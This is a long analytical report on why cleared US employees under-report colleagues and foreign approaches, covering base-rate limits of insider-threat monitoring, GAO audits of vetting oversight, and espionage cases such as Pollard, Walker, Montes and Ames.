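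Many also feared what a report would do to the colleague. Supervisors said they preferred the personnel department, which could choose from a range of penalties, to the security office, where a person either kept the clearance or lost both it and the job. Once they had reported someone, they could no longer help. A few supervisors liked the security office because it could quickly remove a troublesome employee, which might take the personnel department years. This use of the system gave colleagues good reason to be wary of it.

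People who report colleagues run a risk. In the 1992 survey, two-fifths of those who had reported wrongdoing said they had suffered retaliation or been threatened with it. Coworkers in the focus groups said that word of a report somehow got out. They also believed that senior staff escaped punishment for conduct that got junior staff fired, which made taking the risk seem pointless.

A person who reports a colleague usually hears nothing back. One supervisor forced herself to tell an investigator that an employee should not hold a clearance. Officials dismissed what she said, and soon afterwards the employee had a complete breakdown. The supervisor said she would think "two or three times" before speaking up again. The central offices that decided on clearances also did not tell local security offices what became of the reports they passed on. Coworkers said that even an email acknowledging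 the report would help.

In the simple model of a loyal target, people report when the burden of reporting is no greater than the expected penalty for silence. Reporting a colleague is a greater burden than reporting a stranger on LinkedIn, because it can end a friendship and harm someone who has done nothing wrong. The expected penalty is probably smaller too, because to punish a coworker who stayed silent, the agency must show that they noticed something and understood what it meant.

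### A short list of unmistakable behaviour

Wood and Marshall-Mies proposed narrowing what people must report. PERSEREC would write a list of behaviours that clearly threatened national security, with examples, and everyone would have to report those. The list would leave out private troubles, and supervisors would instead refer people who had them to an employee assistance program, which offers confidential counselling and practical help. The security office would protect the identity of anyone who asked for confidentiality, acknowledge each report and, where appropriate, say what had come of it.

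The two reviewers disagreed about how much clearer rules and better training could achieve. Giacalone expected them to raise reporting slightly. Sarbin doubted that any policy, however explicit, would overcome the social norm against informing on colleagues, except where the conduct was flagrant. A short list of reportable conduct is compatible with both views, because it asks coworkers to report only flagrant conduct.

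PERSEREC completed the list in 2005. According to PERSEREC's *Past Achievements*, counterintelligence agencies reviewed and edited it, and the Defense Department attached it to its instruction on counterintelligence reporting. PERSEREC also turned it into a brochure for staff. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Personnel Security for Industry & Academia* describes the behaviours in the brochure as serious and requiring "little or no speculation".

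A later government leaflet, DCSA's *Reporting the Threat*, contains many items of this kind, such as taking classified material out of a secure area without authority or storing it at home. A coworker can recognise these acts without judging anyone's character. But the leaflet also includes trying to expand one's access by volunteering for assignments beyond one's normal duties, which ambitious employees often do. A Department of Defense handout lists at least 19 reportable indicators, including unexplained user accounts and "unexplained storage of encrypted data", which only some employees could recognise.

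SEAD 3 also brought personal problems back into the rules. It requires people to report colleagues for alcohol abuse, excessive debt, apparent mental health problems that might affect their ability to protect secrets, and any activity that raises doubts about their eligibility. The short list remained in use as a training aid, but it did not replace the broad duty that had confused people.

There seem to be no published figures on whether the list raised reporting. Wood and Marshall-Mies had asked for a record of who made each report and a regular survey of what staff had seen and whether they had reported it, which would have settled the question. PERSEREC counts the list among its achievements because the department adopted it, but adoption doesn't show that reporting rose.

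### Clear rules are not enough

Later research gives some reason to doubt that a lack of clarity was the main problem. In *Personnel Security Underreporting* (2019), Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues took serious events already recorded in other Pentagon databases and looked for matching reports in the security system. They found none for 91 to 98 percent of positive drug tests, 82 to 92 percent of sexual assaults and 66 to 73 percent of criminal investigations. The percentages vary with how strictly they matched the records.

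These failures involve everyone who should have passed the information on, including commanders and security managers, so they do not measure coworker reporting. Some reports may also have been filed under a different heading or arrived too late to match. Yet a positive drug test is very clear evidence, and an official who has the result does not need to guess what it means. If most such results never reach the security system, a clearer list for coworkers can solve only part of the problem. In other PERSEREC research from the same year, on supervisors, some of the specialists interviewed pointed to a further cause, saying that the department did too little to hold people accountable for failing to report.

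The same reluctance appears outside government. Holden, Munro and colleagues (2025), in *The pull to do nothing would be strong*, interviewed people at 16 financial services organisations about reporting a coworker who might be a threat to the firm. They found confusion about how reporting worked, and some participants said both that they would report and that they would not. The researchers concluded that employees wanted to report, "but not at their own expense".

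The interviewees were bank staff rather than clearance holders, and they could only say what they thought they would do. Still, their answers closely resemble those that American officials gave two decades earlier, so the reluctance to report is unlikely to come only from quirks in Pentagon rules. Holden and colleagues also say there is little evidence that coworker reporting works.

Their remedies, which WaterISAC's *In-Depth Research Report Examines the Barriers for Insider Threat Reporting* (2024) summarises for water utilities, include clear policies that managers apply consistently, continuing training and better publicity for reporting programmes. They also recommend incentives for employees who report, which is riskier. A reward could make up for some of what employees lose by reporting, but it would also appeal to people with a grudge and confirm the suspicion that colleagues are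 watching each other for gain. Protection from retaliation seems a safer place to start. The share of federal employees who reported the wrongdoing they saw rose from 30 percent in 1983 to 50 percent in 1992, and the survey report suggested that a 1989 law protecting whistleblowers might partly explain the rise.

### Trust and the fear of asking for help

Critics of these duties worry more about how they change employees' behaviour than about the reports that coworkers fail to make. An employee who knows that colleagues must report signs of depression has a reason to hide them, and may also avoid a counsellor for fear that someone will notice.

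There is good evidence that people fear seeking help will harm their careers, but less that coworker reporting causes this fear. *Cleared DoD Employees at Risk* (Wood and Fischer, 2002) found that cleared staff often suspected that using official counselling programmes would cost them their clearance, and that some went to counsellors outside the federal system instead. A 2018 PERSEREC study found that almost half of the service members who might need mental health support did not seek it, and that these people worried more about their careers than those who did. Neither study isolates the effect of requiring colleagues to report each other. People might be just as afraid of their own doctor's records or of the questions on a clearance form.

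The fear is partly exaggerated. *Suicide-Related Incident Reporting in DoD's Personnel Security Program* (Dickerhoof, Youpa and colleagues, 2018) compared 1,683 suicide-related security reports from fiscal year 2016 with the rest of that year's 42,708 reports. Officials formally denied or revoked the clearance in 1.1 percent of the suicide-related cases and 1.4 percent of the others. About 12 percent of the people in each group lost their eligibility in some way. But officials suspended access in 16 percent of the suicide-related cases, and took an average of 7.9 months to reach a decision, compared with 5.4 months for other reports. A coworker who reports a suicidal colleague is therefore unlikely to end that person's career, but may add months of uncertainty when the colleague is already in crisis.

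Defenders of the duty reply that an early report can bring help. *Clearance Holders' Reporting Responsibilities*, a guide for cleared staff, gives this as one of the reasons to report a coworker. Jeffrey Carney, a convicted spy, made the same case from prison, saying that if someone had told his supervisor he was not coping, it "would have been enough to stop the process, at least for a while". Carney had an interest in sharing the blame, and one man's hindsight is weak evidence. He also wanted a supervisor to step in, which is closer to what Wood and Marshall-Mies recommended for private troubles than to a report in a security file.

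Officials have tried to reassure people who need treatment that the government is concerned about behaviour, not diagnosis (Defense One, 2022). DCSA (2024) tells clearance holders that getting treatment may count in their favour, but also that avoiding care they need can raise security concerns. That warning may frighten someone who has already put off treatment for a year.

Several managers told Wood and Marshall-Mies that senior officials, security staff and counsellors in their own agencies disagreed about whether people who reported their own problems had a safe harbour during treatment. Until an agency settles this question, a coworker cannot honestly tell a friend that a report will help.

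A better arrangement would keep reporting compulsory for conduct such as removing or copying secrets, and let people take worries about a coworker's drinking, debt or depression to a supervisor or counsellor who does not have to inform the security office. It would need exceptions for danger to life and for a colleague who plainly cannot handle secrets safely. The security office would lose some early warnings, but coworkers give it very few now.

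## What agencies do with reports, and the monitoring that backs them

Reports about colleagues and reports about strangers usually go to the same person. At an American defence contractor, this is the facility security officer, who manages the company's classified work for the government and often also handles visitor badges and travel forms. What a report achieves depends partly on how many others the officer has to read, and partly on whether anyone further up the chain can connect it to other information.

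### From the company to the FBI

When the radar engineer who wrote two papers for "Grace Tan" tells the security officer about a later request for something not available online, the officer can check a few things within the hour, such as whether the consulting firm exists and whether anyone else at the company has heard from it. If the contact still looks suspicious, she sends a suspicious contact report to DCSA. For possible espionage, she also writes to the FBI. She does not have to prove that Tan is a spy, and she could hardly do so from one company's reports alone.

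A counterintelligence agent may then interview the engineer. The agent will want the original messages, the payment details and the exact wording of Tan's questions, since a recruiter's questions show what her side knows and what it still lacks. The agent will also want to know what the engineer sent her, so he is both a witness and someone whose clearance is in doubt. He will probably talk less freely if the interview begins with his clearance, so an agency could learn more by letting the agent finish before anyone opens a clearance review.

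Analysts then look for other reports that share a detail with his, such as a name, an email address or a payment account. If they find some, they have to decide whether to warn other likely targets. A warning protects people who have not yet answered, but if many promising contacts stop replying in the same week, the recruiter may realize that someone has reported him. If the agency waits, it can follow the payments and perhaps find people who have already agreed to help, but the recruiter can approach more targets in the meantime. The first of the 13 fake consulting websites was about two and a half years old when the FBI seized them. The public accounts do not give the date of the first report, so it is hard to say how long the FBI knew about the sites and chose to wait.

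Few reports can lead to an investigation of their own. In Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries*, a DCSA official says that the FBI opens an espionage case every 12 hours on average, or about 730 a year, and that his agency ends up with 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports of enemy activity a year. Even if every FBI case had begun with one of those reports, at least four in five reports would not have started a case. The rest can still be useful because ten reports may belong to the same case, and others may feed the warnings that DCSA sends to companies.

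### Asking the target to play along

Occasionally an agency asks the person who reported an approach to pretend to accept it. That person becomes a double agent, who appears to work for one intelligence service while really working for its opponent.

William Sebold's case is among the best documented, and the FBI has published a history of it. Sebold, a German-born American who had worked in aircraft factories, went to Germany in 1939 to visit his mother. German agents pressed him to return to the United States as a spy, and he agreed because he feared for his relatives in Germany. Someone had stolen his passport, so he had an innocent reason to visit the American consulate in Cologne. There he told the staff about the recruitment and offered to work with the FBI.

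The Germans trained him in codes and microphotography and sent him to New York in February 1940 under the name Harry Sawyer. The FBI set him up in a Manhattan office where hidden agents could film his meetings with German spies. FBI agents also ran the shortwave radio station on Long Island that he was supposed to operate. For 16 months the station was a main link between the spies in New York and their superiors, and it sent more than 300 messages to Germany. In 1941 the FBI arrested 33 people, all of whom pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial.

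Sebold's report exposed a whole network, but the conditions were unusual. He came forward before he had done anything for the Germans, and the FBI controlled the channel through which he and the others reported to the Germans. A double agent also has to hand over something believable, so officials must decide how much true information to give away. Sebold took a serious risk, because his family was still within the Gestapo's reach.

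Reporting an approach before cooperating with the recruiter matters a great deal to the target. Sebold told the consulate first and then followed instructions, whereas the Navy veteran Robert Hoffman delivered secrets and only later said he had been setting a trap. A target who wants to play along has to leave that decision to the agency. Most targets will never become double agents, since an agency gains less from one when the recruiter is a fake profile run from abroad by someone nobody can arrest. Agencies would do well to say so in training, because employees may fear that one report will commit them to years of secret meetings.

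### How many reports arrive

DCSA officials have given the most useful figures. David Cattler, then the agency's director, said in August 2025 that it had received more than 32,000 suspicious contact reports in the previous year and considered 3,000 to 4,000 of them (9 to 13 percent) serious (Joyce 2025, *DCSA Director*). The official whom Air University quotes gave a total of 30,000 reports a year, of which 4,000 or 5,000 (13 to 17 percent) were credible.

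Neither official explained what makes a report "serious" or "credible", or said how many reports led to an arrest, a warning or a blocked recruitment. The two may also have been describing different years. We can conclude only that DCSA's own staff think roughly a tenth to a sixth of the reports deserve a closer look.

The 32,000 reports a year are a small total for the about 13,000 contractor facilities DCSA oversees, at roughly two and a half per facility. Cattler said that one large defence contractor counts 65,000 phishing attempts a month. Most phishing is bulk fraud of no interest to counterintelligence, but the comparison suggests that employees and security officers discard many incidents before they reach DCSA.

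The reports help DCSA describe what recruiters are doing. Its latest analysis puts "exploitation of experts", which covers paid consultations and approaches to specialists, at 21 percent, and exploitation of business activities, such as partnerships and supplier relationships, at 16 percent. The fake consulting firms fit the first category well. But these figures depend on what people notice and report, so a method that targets rarely recognise will look less common than it is.

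DCSA responded with an awareness campaign that asks companies to update their training and encourages employees to file more suspicious contact reports, which would give the agency more reports to review.

### Why most reports are false alarms

MITRE's training trial makes it possible to estimate how much more. Staff who had practised reported 54.7 percent of malicious messages and 18.2 percent of harmless ones. Suppose that 10,000 messages from strangers reach a workforce like this and that 1 in 100 is malicious. Staff report about 55 of the 100 malicious messages and about 1,802 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The share of reports that are real is

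(0.547 × 100) / (0.547 × 100 + 0.182 × 9,900) ≈ 0.029

or about 3 percent. An analyst who spends 20 minutes on each report would need more than 600 hours to find the 55 real ones.

This is the base-rate problem. When the thing people are looking for is rare, even a fairly good detector produces mostly false alarms. Better training does not remove the problem. Staff who had only read slides reported 31 percent of malicious messages and 8.5 percent of harmless ones, so they would send in about 870 reports, 31 of them real. Staff who had practised would catch 24 more malicious messages but add about 960 false alarms, or 40 for each extra catch. The table shows the share of reports that would be real at different base rates. Its last column assumes that practised staff report only 1 percent of harmless messages.

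| Malicious share of messages | Slides only | Slides and practice | Practice, with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29% | 25% | 86% |
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 3% | 36% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 5% |

The trial's false-alarm rate is probably higher than the rate for a whole inbox would be, because most office mail comes from colleagues and nobody would think to report it. But malicious messages would also be rarer in a whole inbox. Screening by companies may also explain why DCSA takes about a tenth of its reports seriously, well above the 3 percent in the example.

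Matching helps because it lets an office count reports about the same sender. Suppose each sender writes to 20 people and, as before, 1 sender in 100 is malicious. On average, about 11 of the 20 report a malicious sender and fewer than 4 report a harmless one. If the office investigates only senders whom at least 8 people have reported, its list includes 94 percent of the malicious senders and about 2 percent of the harmless ones. A third of the senders on the list are malicious, whereas 3 percent of individual reports concern a malicious sender.

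The calculation assumes that the 20 people decide independently, and it doesn't cover a recruiter with a single target, because there is never a second report. To connect that case with others, an analyst needs a database they can search for details shared across companies.

A short trigger list works earlier, by changing what people report. Staff might have to report a stranger only if the stranger offers money for written work or asks for something that is not public. If staff using such a list report 40 percent of malicious messages and 1 percent of harmless ones, the office receives 139 reports from the same 10,000 messages, 40 of them real. That is about 15 fewer real reports and 1,700 fewer false ones than without the list.

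Those rates are invented, and there seems to be no published trial of such a list for messages from strangers. The lost reports would also mostly be about first messages, which contain few of the triggers. An office could still accept those reports through a button in the mail program. Software could hold them until several people had flagged the same sender, so nobody would have to read them before then.

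### Executive Order 13587 and the insider-threat programs

All of this still depends on someone choosing to report. Agencies need ways to detect people who volunteer to spy, or who were recruited and are content with it, without relying on them to confess.

In October 2011 President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, after the Army analyst Chelsea Manning had copied hundreds of thousands of government documents and given them to WikiLeaks. According to *National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF) Mission*, a page from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the president directed every agency with access to classified information to set up an insider-threat program, a unit meant to prevent, detect and respond to harm by the organisation's own trusted people. The order also created a task force, under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, to help agencies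 set up these programs. Minimum standards followed in November 2012.

The standards require a senior official in charge, awareness training for employees, monitoring of what users do on classified networks, and trained staff who can draw on personnel, security and counterintelligence files. Combining the files matters because each office sees only part of a person's conduct. For example, the personnel department may know about a reprimand, the computer department may know about large downloads at midnight, and only the security office may know about an undeclared trip.

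The programs cover leaks and workplace violence as well as spying. Joyce notes that the Pentagon set up a central insider-threat office after the leaks by Manning and Edward Snowden and the 2013 mass shooting at the Washington Navy Yard, where a contractor killed 12 people. In 2025 DCSA began placing its own insider-threat staff in military commands and bases.

Cleared contractors must also run monitoring programs. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency restated the requirements in a May 2026 letter: a written plan, a US citizen in charge whose clearance matches the facility's, and a way to gather, combine and report warning signs. Program staff take specialised training once, and all cleared employees take awareness training every year. The person in charge may also be the facility security officer, so in a small firm the same person may receive employees' reports and run the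 program that looks for warning signs.

Monitoring software can record which files someone opens, copies or prints. Some systems also record what they type and what is on their screen. Analysts compare the record with the person's job and usual habits. The results are often ambiguous, since someone who opens files from another project may be stealing them or may just be new and eager.

Logging activity on office computers does little to persuade loyal staff to report offers, because a person who refuses one on a private account and says nothing leaves no trace in the logs. It has more effect on someone who has accepted an offer and starts collecting documents.

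### Continuous vetting and financial disclosure

Agencies used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret access about every five years and people with Secret access about every ten. In between, they relied largely on what people chose to tell them. Continuous vetting fills these gaps with automated checks of criminal, financial, travel and other records. If police arrest a clearance holder, the agency may now learn of it within days. The Pentagon had enrolled all its clearance holders in continuous vetting by late 2021.

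The main argument for monitoring is that nearly all known American spies seem to have passed their first vetting honestly and decided to spy later, so a more thorough initial check would have missed them. A person must still review each alert to confirm that the record belongs to the right individual and is relevant to security.

Financial disclosure is an older tool. Executive Order 12968 requires people with regular access to especially sensitive secrets, such as the identities of covert agents, to file an annual statement of their finances and those of their spouses and dependent children. President Clinton signed the order the year after the arrest of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had lived conspicuously beyond his salary. An annual statement may expose a spy like Ames, but a $1,500 fee for a paper would barely show. It also doesn't help detect unpaid spies, who made up most of the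 recent offenders in Herbig's study.

Researchers are trying to find better warning signs. MITRE has developed ways to measure how much people worry about money, which it says the size of a debt does not capture. It has also assembled data on 45,000 background investigations to study patterns of behaviour. Its planned work includes guidance on how serious an event should be before it triggers an alert, which might reduce false alarms, and a study of how insider-threat programs could monitor "AI employees". The MITRE brochure that describes these projects gives no success rates.

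The base-rate problem limits these methods too. Herbig counted 209 Americans who had committed espionage-related offences since 1947, while some 20 million people have held clearances since the Second World War, a ratio of roughly one in 100,000. Suppose a program watches a million people, ten of whom are spies, and its software correctly classifies 99 percent of spies and 99 percent of everyone else. It would flag the ten spies along with about 10,000 innocent people. The true number of spies is presumably higher, because Herbig could count only known cases. Even if there were ten times as many, the software would flag about 100 innocent people for every spy.

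### What auditors have found

The public record of these programs mostly covers activity and paperwork, with little information on how many spies they catch. Much of it comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) examined how DCSA oversees contractors. In fiscal year 2025, the agency spent more than $160 million on this work and relied on over 470 staff, who completed more than 4,600 security reviews and documented over 800 security violations and over 1,000 open vulnerabilities. Dividing the spending by the number of reviews gives about $35,000 per review, although the staff also did other work. The figure excludes what companies spend on their own programs.

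DCSA carries out less than 40 percent of the inspections it is supposed to, according to GAO. Contractors must cover their insider-threat programs in their annual self-inspections, and in many years that may be the only check a program gets. A company with a good written plan could easily pass even if it neglects the reports it receives.

The auditors also found that DCSA's computer system lacks the analytic tools to spot risks and regional trends easily. If the system that holds suspicious contact reports has the same problem, that is a serious weakness, because matching reports depends on noticing, for example, that an engineer in Ohio and another in Texas had the same client. DCSA's counterintelligence staff may have better tools than its inspectors, but there is no evidence of this in GAO's published summary.

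The Pentagon originally planned to finish its new vetting software, the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), in 2019. Seven years later, it still has no reliable schedule for the work, according to a GAO finding reported in ExecutiveGov's *GAO Warns of Ongoing Schedule Gaps in NBIS Personnel Vetting Program*.

The most worrying finding is about the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees clearances across the government. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter sent to the acting Director in July, states that over 60 percent of selected data that ODNI used for this oversight in fiscal year 2024 was not reliable enough. In the underlying review, GAO analysed data from ODNI and seven other agencies and recommended a process for checking the figures that agencies send in. ODNI raised concerns but did not explicitly agree or disagree.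 ODNI had carried out only 48 percent of the recommendations GAO made to it five years earlier, compared with 77 percent across the government.

These data covered clearances in general, not reports of approaches. But the same office issued SEAD 3, and if it cannot trust its figures on how agencies grant clearances, it probably has no better figures on how they treat the people who report.

### Cuts at the intelligence director's office

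ODNI has lost many of its staff. In August 2025 then-director Tulsi Gabbard announced a plan to cut the workforce by nearly half, according to MeriTalk's *Acting DNI Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs*. The office said it had already shrunk by nearly 30 percent. The following month Government Executive (2025) reported severe cuts at the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, the part of ODNI that houses the insider-threat task force. Only Congress can abolish the centre, but the administration could leave it with too few people to do its job.

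Gabbard left in June 2026, and the acting director, Bill Pulte, made further cuts. The first round was small. CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* cites a source who said the people affected had no tasks or outdated ones. By late July, Pulte had announced a fifth round and said the dismissals had removed about 30 percent of the staff in total. *Trump's new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil*, by Lillis, Holmes and colleagues, reports that CNN could not confirm this. Many of the people Pulte described as fired had instead returned to the agencies that had lent them.

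Some in both parties supported a smaller ODNI. Mike Casey, a former head of its counterintelligence centre, told CNN that some parts had grown too big. But he criticised how the cuts were made, saying "They haven't really rethought the things it does, they've just fired people."

Jay Clayton, who took over in August, has been undoing some of his predecessors' decisions. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that he wants to return the office to traditional work such as coordinating the intelligence agencies. In November NBC News reported that he was asking some of the staff who had been let go to come back, according to an extract in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026).

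None of these accounts measures how the cuts affected insider-threat programs. Agencies and companies do the daily work, and DCSA belongs to the Pentagon, so a contractor's report would still reach someone. ODNI sets common standards, trains program staff and does some checking of whether the programs work. Its task-force page lists training for 2026, so it had at least planned to continue the training. Damage to the standards and checks might take years to appear, and GAO had found ODNI's oversight data unreliable even for the year before the cuts began.

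### Privacy and false accusation

Insider-threat programs collect far more than evidence of spying. People use office computers to write to doctors, lawyers and unions, and some report their boss's wrongdoing to an inspector general. They may not send these messages if they know that the security office records what they type. Executive Order 13587 prohibits the programs from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect, but an analyst may have to read a message to find out that it is protected.

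Defenders of monitoring answer that users accept it when they log in to a government network, and that they can conduct private business elsewhere. This argument is good for a classified network but weaker when a program also draws on ordinary office email, personnel files and bank records.

Defenders can also point to training in privacy law, which DCSA includes in its courses for contractors' program staff. The FBI's privacy lawyers prepared slides on the subject for federal agencies, but ODNI has not released them to the public and notes that they do not meet the minimum standards on their own. Recording the analysts' own searches and letting an inspector general check a sample would help more, because training cannot show whether analysts obey the rules.

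False accusations can do even more harm. Sherry Chen, a hydrologist at the National Weather Service, visited her parents in China in 2012 and met a former classmate who had become a senior official. After returning to the United States, she asked a contact at another federal agency about American dams, and the contact reported her. The FBI arrested her in 2014. Prosecutors dropped the charges five months later, but the Commerce Department, which runs the Weather Service, still moved to dismiss her. In 2021 Republican staff of a Senate committee accused the department's internal security unit of opening baseless investigations, often into employees of Chinese descent, and the department closed the unit. The department agreed in 2022 to pay Chen about $1.8 million.

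Supporters of insider-threat programs can fairly say that an alert is only a reason to investigate. They can also say that a quick check may clear someone whom colleagues would otherwise suspect for months, if the program follows up well. For example, an employee who seems drunk at work may be a diabetic with low blood sugar, and a good program would find this out within days and delete the alert. Its team would include a psychologist and someone from personnel as well as investigators, because far more insider incidents come from carelessness or strain than from espionage.

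Agencies could also publish how many people their programs flag each year, how many they clear and how long that takes, without revealing their methods. Employees deciding whether to report an odd message or a worrying colleague would then have some idea of what happens after a report.

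## Espionage cases in which reporting worked, failed or could not apply

The public knows far more about failures of reporting than about successes. A failure may lead to a trial and an official inquiry, but after a success the recruiter stops making contact and the paperwork stays in a closed file. Known cases can still show how many spies ever received a recruitment offer they could have reported, and what happened when somebody noticed something wrong.

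### How many spies had an offer to report

Herbig grouped the 209 American offenders in her study by when they began offending and, where she could, recorded whether they had volunteered or been recruited.

| How they began | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered | 34 | 47 | 39 |
| Recruited by a foreign intelligence service | 26 | 15 | 16 |
| Recruited by a friend or relative | 7 | 12 | 11 |
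| Share recruited by a foreign service | 39% | 20% | 24% |

In the most recent group, 59 percent volunteered and 41 percent were recruited. Foreign intelligence services recruited 16 of the 27 recruits, so a duty to report an outsider's offer is relevant to about a quarter of the group. As worded, SEAD 3 also covers a friend or relative's attempt to obtain secrets, but the other 11 recruits would have had to inform on someone close to them.

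A quarter may be too high an estimate for reporting rules, which bind mainly clearance holders. In the recent group, 44 percent held no current clearance when they began. Some relied on accomplices or memory, and others had kept papers from an earlier job. If the same proportion applies to the 16, only about nine of them held a clearance. The group also includes people who leaked secrets to the American public without being recruited by a foreign service. Herbig counts seven such disclosures, but excluding seven volunteers would raise the share only from 24 to 27 percent.

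The rules on foreign contacts can take effect before anyone makes an offer. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) covers 150 spies. Foreign intelligence services had recruited two-fifths of those with relatives, close relationships or business connections abroad, but only 6 percent of the rest. This supports asking about such ties, but everyone in the comparison was a spy, so it doesn't show how likely a person with foreign ties is to become one.

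### Approaches that left no case

All these figures describe people whom the authorities caught or identified. Herbig and Wiskoff note that the figures omit spies whose cases remain classified, spies whom officials identified but did not prosecute (often to keep secrets out of court), and spies whom nobody has found. Policy also affects the count. Herbig and Wiskoff attribute a threefold rise in public cases in the 1980s partly to new laws and a greater willingness to prosecute.

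Databases of spies also omit people who reported an approach and never spied, which distorts the comparison between volunteers and recruits. If the FBI stops someone who has offered secrets to an embassy, that person still counts as an offender, because attempted espionage is a crime. Someone who receives an offer and reports it has committed no crime and is not listed. Herbig and Wiskoff found that all but one of the Americans whom foreign services recruited went on to pass information, whereas the authorities intercepted about a quarter of all 150 offenders before they passed any. Anyone who stopped a recruitment by reporting it would not be among the 150, so these figures do not show that reporting never stops a recruitment.

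The better reporting works, the fewer of the remaining spies it could have reached. If the duty to report had stopped half of the people whom foreign services would otherwise have recruited since 1990, the 16 known recruits would be what remained of 32. Without the duty, such recruits would then have made up 32 of 82 offenders, or 39 percent. If the duty had stopped four-fifths of them, they would have made up 80 of 130 without it, or 62 percent. Conviction records alone cannot show which of these figures is closest to the truth.

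Volunteers are probably also easier to catch. Many of them approach embassies that the FBI watches, while recruits have an intelligence officer to teach them caution. If volunteers are easier to catch, recruits make up a larger share of all spies than of known spies.

The share of spies who were active for five years or more fell from 37 percent in the earliest group to 18 percent in the most recent, a trend Herbig finds heartening. But her study could not include someone who began in 2010 and was still spying undetected when she finished it, and that person may turn out to have spied for many years. Some of the decline may therefore disappear as more cases come to light.

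Individual cases cannot settle how often reporting works either. They are more useful for seeing where a warning got through and where it stopped.

### A package on a Friday afternoon

Jonathan Pollard, a civilian analyst in US Navy intelligence, began passing secrets to Israel in 1984. He had sought out the contact himself, so he had no approach to report, and any report would have had to come from the people around him.

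According to Wood and Marshall-Mies, Pollard's supervisor noticed that Pollard had lied about his dealings with another agency, was late with his work, and requested so many Top Secret documents that they burdened the clerk who logged them. The supervisor concluded that Pollard was a poor employee and resolved to get rid of him, but did not suspect a security problem. If the supervisor had succeeded, Pollard might have taken his clearance to another office.

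Late one Friday afternoon, a coworker saw Pollard leave the building with a package of Top Secret papers and join his wife in a car. The coworker reported it, and investigators confirmed that Pollard was regularly removing many classified documents. The FBI arrested him in November 1985, within weeks of the report, and a judge later sentenced him to life in prison.

The coworker could make the report without judging Pollard's character or guessing his motive. It reached a supervisor who already had several odd facts about Pollard and could now see what connected them. But it came after more than a year of spying, so it only limited the damage.

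Jerry Whitworth's colleagues in the Navy watched him copy a sensitive communications line without permission, saw classified papers in his personal locker and knew that he took classified material home. According to Wood and Marshall-Mies, the colleagues assumed he was keeping up with his work. That assumption would be right in most such cases, because careless or overworked people greatly outnumber spies. This is a good reason to require people to report the removal of secrets whatever the apparent motive, as PERSEREC's short list later did.

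John Walker, a Navy communications specialist who had been selling secrets to the Soviet Union since the late 1960s, recruited his friend Whitworth in the mid-1970s and later his own brother and son. In 1984 Whitworth, looking for a way out, wrote anonymously to the FBI in San Francisco as "RUS" and offered to expose a spy ring in return for immunity. The FBI replied through newspaper advertisements and tried to arrange a meeting, but he broke off contact within months. A published promise of leniency might have helped, but it would have had to be very generous because he had been spying for about nine years.

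Walker's former wife, Barbara, exposed the ring. In November 1984 she told an FBI agent in Massachusetts about his spying. She had been drinking, and she had obvious reasons to resent him. The agent filed her account as needing no further action, and nobody followed it up until a supervisor reviewed the file several months later. The FBI arrested Walker in May 1985, and Whitworth surrendered soon afterwards. The agent's doubts were understandable, but a former spouse with a grudge may also be the person who knows most. The agent could have checked parts of her story, such as Walker's Navy posts and his travel, without deciding whether she was reliable.

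### A suspicion in a file

Ana Montes was the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba, and she spied for Cuba throughout her 16 years at the agency. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), Cuban intelligence recruited her in late 1984, when she was a paralegal at the Justice Department. A fellow graduate student had introduced them. Montes opposed American policy in Central America and wanted to help, so a duty to report the approach would probably not have led her to report it.

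She also gave her colleagues little to notice, because she usually memorised what she read at the office and typed it up at home instead of carrying documents out. In 1996 a colleague nevertheless told a DIA security officer that he had a feeling she might be under Cuban influence. The officer interviewed her, she admitted nothing, and he filed the matter away.

By 1998 the FBI and other agencies were looking for an unidentified Cuban agent inside the US intelligence community. The FBI at first thought the agent most likely worked for the CIA. One important lead was that the agent had travelled to the US naval base at Guantanamo Bay, but a search for records of the trip produced nothing, partly because the military's Air Mobility Command routinely destroyed its records after six months. The DIA officer did not hear about the investigation until 2000, when he remembered his interview with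 Montes and helped connect her to the case. The FBI arrested her in September 2001, and a court sentenced her to 25 years in prison.

The Office of Inspector General blamed the poor exchange of information before then on "management indifference; interagency rivalry; personal rancor", among other causes. It found that once investigators had identified Montes as a suspect, their work was "a model of efficiency and effectiveness". The delay arose because, for years, the people searching for a spy and the person who had once suspected her did not share what they knew.

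Filing the report away was less clearly a mistake. In 1996 the officer had only a colleague's hunch and Montes's denial, and fully investigating everyone suspected on such grounds would harm many innocent people. The inspector general describes a separate warning about Montes, which a DIA counterintelligence agent traced to someone who "simply did not care for" her. An office that receives vague suspicions should expect some to come from dislike. A reasonable approach is to record what the person reporting saw, do a limited check, and make the record available to investigators who later look for a spy with particular travel, access or contacts. The inspector general recommended a joint evaluation of how agencies share information in espionage cases, which could have worked out how to handle such reports.

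### Authorised meetings and missing reports

Aldrich Ames, the CIA's counterintelligence branch chief for Soviet operations, had permission to meet Soviet officials. From March 1984 he also helped a local CIA office assess Soviet embassy staff in Washington as possible sources. His supervisor, the local office and the FBI all approved the contacts, and he had to report every one, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994).

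In April 1985 the CIA believed that Ames was assessing a Soviet diplomat, Sergey Chuvakhin, through their meetings. Instead, Ames went to the embassy and left an envelope for its senior KGB officer, offering information and asking for $50,000. He volunteered, so he had no approach to disclose. His permission to meet Soviets also gave him an innocent explanation for visits that would otherwise have looked alarming.

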